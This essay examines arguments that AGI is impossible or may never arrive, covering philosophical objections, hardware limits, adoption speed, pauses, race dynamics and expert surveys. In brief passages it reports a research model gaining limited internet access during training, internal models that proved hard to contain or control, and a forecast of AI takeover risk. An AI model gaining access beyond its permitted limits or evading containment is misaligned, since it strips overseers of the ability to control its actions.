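The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a related objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). As Fjelland summarises it, computers have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice, so they can't acquire intelligence like ours. Much of what people know is skill, such as riding a bicycle or sensing that a guest wants to leave, and they can't fully state it as rules. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, reply that Dreyfus was criticising rule-based systems that couldn't learn. Neural networks do learn skills that nobody has written down, including much of what a robotaxi does in traffic. Landgrebe and Smith revive the objection in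 their second edition, arguing that practical skill operates below consciousness and that nobody could ever collect training data for it. This may explain why robots still have trouble in kitchens. But a robot can collect its own data by trying things, as a child does, so Landgrebe and Smith need to show why that could never be enough.

### The missing premises

To prove that AGI is impossible or out of reach, each of these arguments would need a further premise that nobody has established.

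| Argument | What it still needs |
|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith, on complex systems | That only an adequate model of a complex system could produce general intelligence, and that no such model could ever exist |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, on learning | That human behaviour, and not just some possible source of data, is intractable to learn, and that AGI must imitate it |
| Lucas and Penrose, on Gödel's theorem | That human mathematicians are consistent and can know it |
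| Roli and colleagues, on organisms | That people find new uses by a process no computer could carry out |
| Dreyfus, on bodies | That a machine can't acquire human skills without a human body and upbringing |

The argument that machines can reach general intelligence is also incomplete, because it relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which is unproved. Even if it is true, a computer that could simulate a brain in principle might need more measurements, time or energy than anyone will ever have.

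## Could AGI be possible and still never arrive?

Even if no proof rules AGI out, it might never arrive. Progress could stop short of it, or people could decide not to build or release it. The idea could also be so vague that no event would count as its arrival.

### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, thinks that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said so on a podcast in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He says people use the term to mean human intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. He pointed out that people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves.

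LeCun also co-wrote a longer version of the argument, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper says that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. Evolution made people good at what kept their ancestors alive. People adapt well to new tasks within that range but do badly outside it, and they seldom notice because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

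The number of possible tasks supports LeCun's side. Suppose the task is to learn which settings of 20 switches turn on a light. There are 2²⁰ settings, or about a million, and each could either turn the light on or leave it off. That makes 2^1,048,576 possible rules, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Almost none of those rules has a pattern, so a person could learn most of them only by memorising about a million separate answers.

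Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he called the brain general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can calculate. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

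Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Hassabis's standard is also too easy to meet, because a person with a pencil and endless paper could carry out any program, but so could a cheap laptop with endless storage, and nobody calls the laptop generally intelligent. His point about chess is better, because people invented it without evolution having prepared them to.

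LeCun expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", according to a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at anything important that people do and could also do useful things that people can't. A machine like that would meet most current definitions of AGI, but they object to the name "AGI" and to the goal of copying people.

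They also predict that specialised systems will beat general ones, because a system that spreads its resources over many tasks has fewer for each. The record so far is mixed. Stockfish still plays chess far better than any LLM, but the ideas for the new spanning-tree algorithm came from GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model.

### An arrival without a date

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Manhattan Project scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and it changed world politics almost immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to have neither an unmistakable beginning nor an immediate effect.

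Kapoor and Narayanan find a problem with every kind of AGI definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its effect on work, but that effect depends on more than the AI system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, so nobody can find out by testing the model in a laboratory. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which is hard to observe from outside. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to train for the tests. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people could identify AGI only after seeing what it did to the world.

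The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the pursuit of AGI to driving to the Bay Area, a destination that is clear from far away and vague up close. A driver leaving New York knows which way to go, but people who live near San Francisco disagree about which towns belong to the region.

The comparison also shows why a vague definition can't keep AGI from arriving. Someone standing in the middle of San Francisco is in the Bay Area, wherever its edge is. Similarly, a system that could do every human job, and learn new ones as quickly as a person, would be AGI by nearly any definition. A vague boundary can produce years of disagreement about whether AGI has arrived, as it has in 2026, but the disagreement would fade if systems went far enough past the boundary.

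Companies that need a date have already had to look for something clearer than the arrival of AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. *Why there is no AGI*, by the newsletter writer natlikethat, reports that the companies removed this clause on 27 April 2026 and replaced it with a fixed date in 2032.

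Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the vagueness is useful to the people selling AI. They say companies choose definitions to suit their finances, then use the promise of AGI to attract public money and escape accountability. They cite Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said people needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also cite the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025, which the Senate later dropped.

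A seller's motive is a good reason to distrust an announcement that AGI has arrived, but it isn't evidence about what machines can do. Hanna and Bender also describe a chatbot as "proficient at one thing", predicting words. That description was already disputable in 2025 and is much harder to defend now that models built on word prediction run experiments and prove theorems.

### Dettmers on the limits of hardware

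Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks physical limits will stop progress short of AGI. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he complains that people discuss AI as if computing were abstract, when it happens in chips that take up space, use energy and cost money.

A chip can calculate only with numbers that have reached its processing units. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic much more efficient but don't help as much with moving the numbers, and Dettmers says that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. A designer could easily add more arithmetic units, but they would sit idle until data arrived.

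His second premise is that "linear progress needs exponential resources". Suppose every tenfold increase in computing adds 10 points to a model's score on some test. If chips become ten times better for the same price every few years, a company can gain 10 points each time without spending more. If chips stop improving, it has to multiply its budget instead:

- $1 billion buys the present score
- $10 billion buys 10 more points
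- $100 billion buys 20 more points
- $1 trillion buys 30 more points

Dettmers thinks AI has reached this stage. He writes that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, reached their best performance for the price in about 2018. Later gains came from improvements that designers could make only once or a few times, such as using fewer bits for each number. Going from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4 lets a chip move up to eight times as many numbers in the same time. But two more halvings would leave a single bit, and Dettmers says any further change would either save memory and reduce speed or increase speed and use more memory. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and wrote that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

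*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) partly supports him. It found that better GPU performance has generally meant higher prices and greater energy use, unlike the progress of ordinary processors in the late twentieth century.

### Dan Fu's reply

A week later Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that AI developers were wasting much of the hardware they already had. Fu is also a vice president at Together AI, which sells computing for AI. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' computing capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Fu added that the models of 2025 had been trained on older chips, so nobody had yet seen what clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs could produce.

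Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would give five times as much useful computing from the same chips, though no real system will get that far. Training with 4-bit numbers could add to the gain. Fu's argument therefore allows for much more progress, but it doesn't remove the limit Dettmers describes.

Dettmers's own work on coding agents shows that better software can greatly improve results without better chips. He started with a small language model that fixed almost none of the bugs in SWE-bench, the set of real programming problems. The model often got function names slightly wrong, so he added software that found the closest real name, which raised its score to 7%. Making sure its commands ended properly raised the score to 14%, and further changes brought it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o scored at the time.

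Dettmers and Fu debated each other in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026). They still disagreed about hardware, but both thought AI's effects would depend on how widely and how well people used it.

### What happened to computing in 2026

Dettmers's forecast has not held up well so far. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew roughly sixfold, but it is still exponential. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew even faster in the year to mid-2026. Epoch attributes this growth largely to newer chips, which is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully.

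The models kept improving too. The best score on Epoch's overall index of AI ability had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored above that trend in November 2026. But Dettmers allowed for up to two more years of scaling, so his deadline hasn't passed.

Using AI has also become much cheaper. Epoch's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a PhD-level science test. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, or 1/750 as much. Dettmers's argument, however, concerns the cost of achieving a better score than any model has so far, which can rise while the cost of matching existing scores falls.

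He is right that the growth can't last. If it continued at 2.5-fold a year for another ten years, the chips sold each quarter would have about 9,500 times as much computing power as today's. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* acknowledges that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit does. Nobody knows whether AI will reach human range and reliability before progress slows, because nobody knows how much computing power that requires.

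Part of Dettmers's case depends on his definition of true AGI, which requires it to do physical work. He thinks robots will have a limited effect because data from the physical world are too expensive to collect. He also says many household robots wouldn't be worth buying, since he can unload his own dishwasher in two minutes. These are reasons to expect few household robots, but they don't count against a system that does every cognitive task and has no body.

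### How fast can people change?

AI companies can add computing power faster than they can learn how their systems behave in real use. Cotra and Narayanan discuss this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* for products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents. To learn from failures in real conditions, developers have to wait for them to happen, and people may not want to be the ones affected. Waymo, for example, has expanded a few districts at a time.

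Kapoor and Narayanan think organisations set a slower limit. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy, because people had to invent products, retrain staff and reorganise companies around them. The two researchers expect the same of AI. In November 2026 they restated this view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

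Slow adoption doesn't delay AGI if AGI only means a system with certain abilities. It could delay AGI for a very long time under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this standard keeps changing, because people switch to other tasks as automation makes the old ones cheap. Suppose people spend $100 on work, and AI learns to do the part that costs $60. Competition then cuts the price of that part by 90%, to $6, and people buy as much of it as before. The work that still needs people costs $40, which is 87% of the new total. The AI's share of the work by value has fallen from 60% to 13%, although the AI hasn't got any worse.

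*The missing quadrant* also describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The results of 2026 fit this. AI found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the reports that models wrote for it. If the gap persists, AI could keep improving at mathematics and programming for years without becoming general by the stricter definitions. But the gap can widen while both abilities improve, so it doesn't show that AI has stopped getting better at open-ended work.

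### Building tools instead

Some researchers think people should stop short of AGI and build more limited systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, proposed a collection of such systems, which he called comprehensive AI services. One service might translate documents and another design circuits, each with a bounded task and limited time and computing. Other services would develop new ones when people needed them. Drexler argued that the collection could eventually do anything a single general agent could, so nobody would need to build the agent.

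Whether this avoids AGI depends on whether one counts each service or the whole collection as the system. No single service would be general, but a collection that could produce a new service for any new task would have about the range of abilities that defines AGI. For Drexler, the important difference is that no part of the collection would pursue broad goals of its own over a long period.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, makes a more restrictive proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre treats AGI as a combination of high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy, and thinks the danger comes from combining all three. A program that predicts protein shapes can be extremely capable without being general or autonomous. To prevent the full combination, Aguirre proposes that governments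 cap the computing used to train a model at 10²⁷ operations and the computing used to run one at 10²⁰ operations a second.

Caps like these are easier to enforce than a ban on "AGI", because inspectors can count chips and operations without agreeing on what intelligence is. But developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of computing, so a cap that prevented AGI one year might not prevent it a few years later unless regulators kept lowering it.

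Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer general systems. A customer who can hand a whole project to one agent doesn't have to choose tools, connect them or check what passes between them. Software that connects several limited tools can also turn them into a more autonomous system, even if the tools' makers didn't intend it.

### Pauses and unreleased models

AI developers sometimes paused their work in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. From 20 September to 1 October, it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that training resumed without live internet access and with a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. Both pauses were temporary, and OpenAI used the longer-term changes to make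 further training safer.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish an AI system's capability, or what tasks it can solve, from its power, or what people allow it to do in the world. They argue that people can keep a very capable system as a tool by limiting its power. That works only if the limits hold, and the September incident, in which a model gained internet access during training, suggests that they don't always.

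Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

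Roitblat argues that AGI depends on its builders for ideas that machines can't yet produce. It also depends on their decision to continue, a choice they would still have even if machines could do everything else. But deciding not to release a model is different from deciding not to build it. If a company trained a system that met every definition of AGI and used it only in its own offices, AGI would have arrived, although the public might not know.

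### Why restraint is hard to sustain

People could choose never to build AGI, but everyone able to build it would have to keep making that choice. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody builds it, the chance that nobody has done so after 50 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the yearly chance is 1%, that figure is about 61%.

Competition pushes that yearly chance up. Imagine two laboratories that would each prefer a world in which both stop to one in which both race. The numbers show how much each outcome is worth to the first laboratory:

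| | The other laboratory stops | The other laboratory continues |
|---|---|---|
| **The first laboratory stops** | 3 | 0 |
| **The first laboratory continues** | 4 | 1 |

Each laboratory gains by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both stopped. Good intentions don't solve this, because a laboratory that stops alone gets the worst result.

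The calculation changes if a government can detect and punish whoever continues. A penalty of 2 would lower the bottom row to 2 and −1, making stopping the better choice in both columns. The payoff of 4 for winning is also realistic only if the winner can control what it has built, which some of the staff quoted by Axios doubt. If winning were worth only 2, each laboratory would prefer to stop if it trusted the other to stop too.

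Trust is harder to establish between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They also argued that nobody can keep AI methods secret for long when hundreds of thousands of people know how to work on them. If they are right, a halt by the United States alone might delay AGI by little more than the American lead, assuming Chinese developers could continue without American work to learn from.

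Past bans on technologies have had mixed results. Dozens of countries have prohibited the cloning of human beings, and nobody is known to have done it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Training a leading AI model is harder to hide than a biology laboratory, since the largest data centres use hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Hiding it would become easier if more efficient methods let someone build AGI with much less computing.

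### What experts expect

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked when AGI will be possible, not whether people will build it. In an early survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could also answer "never". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the 170 responses.

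A decade later, the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation.

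In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel study on the future of AI research, which included a survey with 475 responses. One of the survey questions was about how to reach AGI rather than when it might arrive.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Answer | Share answering "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Year with a 50% chance of a machine that can do most professions | 2040 (median) | 4.1% |
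| Müller and Bostrom | Year with a 90% chance of such a machine | 2075 (median) | 16.5% |
| Grace and colleagues | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2047 | – |
| Grace and colleagues | Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2116 | – |
| AAAI panel | Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely | – |

The 16.5% may include people who thought such a machine was likely, because someone who gave it an 80% chance of ever existing would also have to answer "never" to the question about 90%. The 4.1% is closer to the share of real doubters, but even they could have thought the chance was 40%.

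The survey results from Grace and colleagues depend heavily on wording. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks, but the forecast dates for the two are 69 years apart. The forecasts also change quickly. The date for high-level machine intelligence was 2060 in the group's survey a year earlier and 2047 in this one.

The survey questions also exclude most of the ways AGI could be possible and still not arrive. The researchers told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which rules out a long halt, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", which rules out slow adoption by organisations. To combine the answers, they fitted a curve that eventually reaches 100% to each person's forecasts, so the method cannot represent a forecast that AGI will never arrive.

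The AAAI result concerns only one route to AGI, scaling, though it is often cited as evidence that AGI is far off. A respondent could doubt that scaling alone would be enough and still expect a new method to succeed within ten years. In the same survey, about 70% opposed a halt to AGI research that would last until people could fully control such systems, so most of these researchers did not want to deliberately prevent AGI.

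All these surveys predate the results of 2026. More recent forecasts come mostly from individuals, and they vary widely even within one company. In December 2025 Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said a "minimal AGI" able to handle many human cognitive tasks could arrive as early as 2028. A month later Hassabis, his co-founder, said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. The two statements are compatible if progress is fast enough, or if Legg's minimal version is a much lower standard than Hassabis has in mind.

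In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. His forecast assumes that very capable systems will exist by 2029. If governments and companies heeded his warning and stopped developing such systems, the systems might not arrive.
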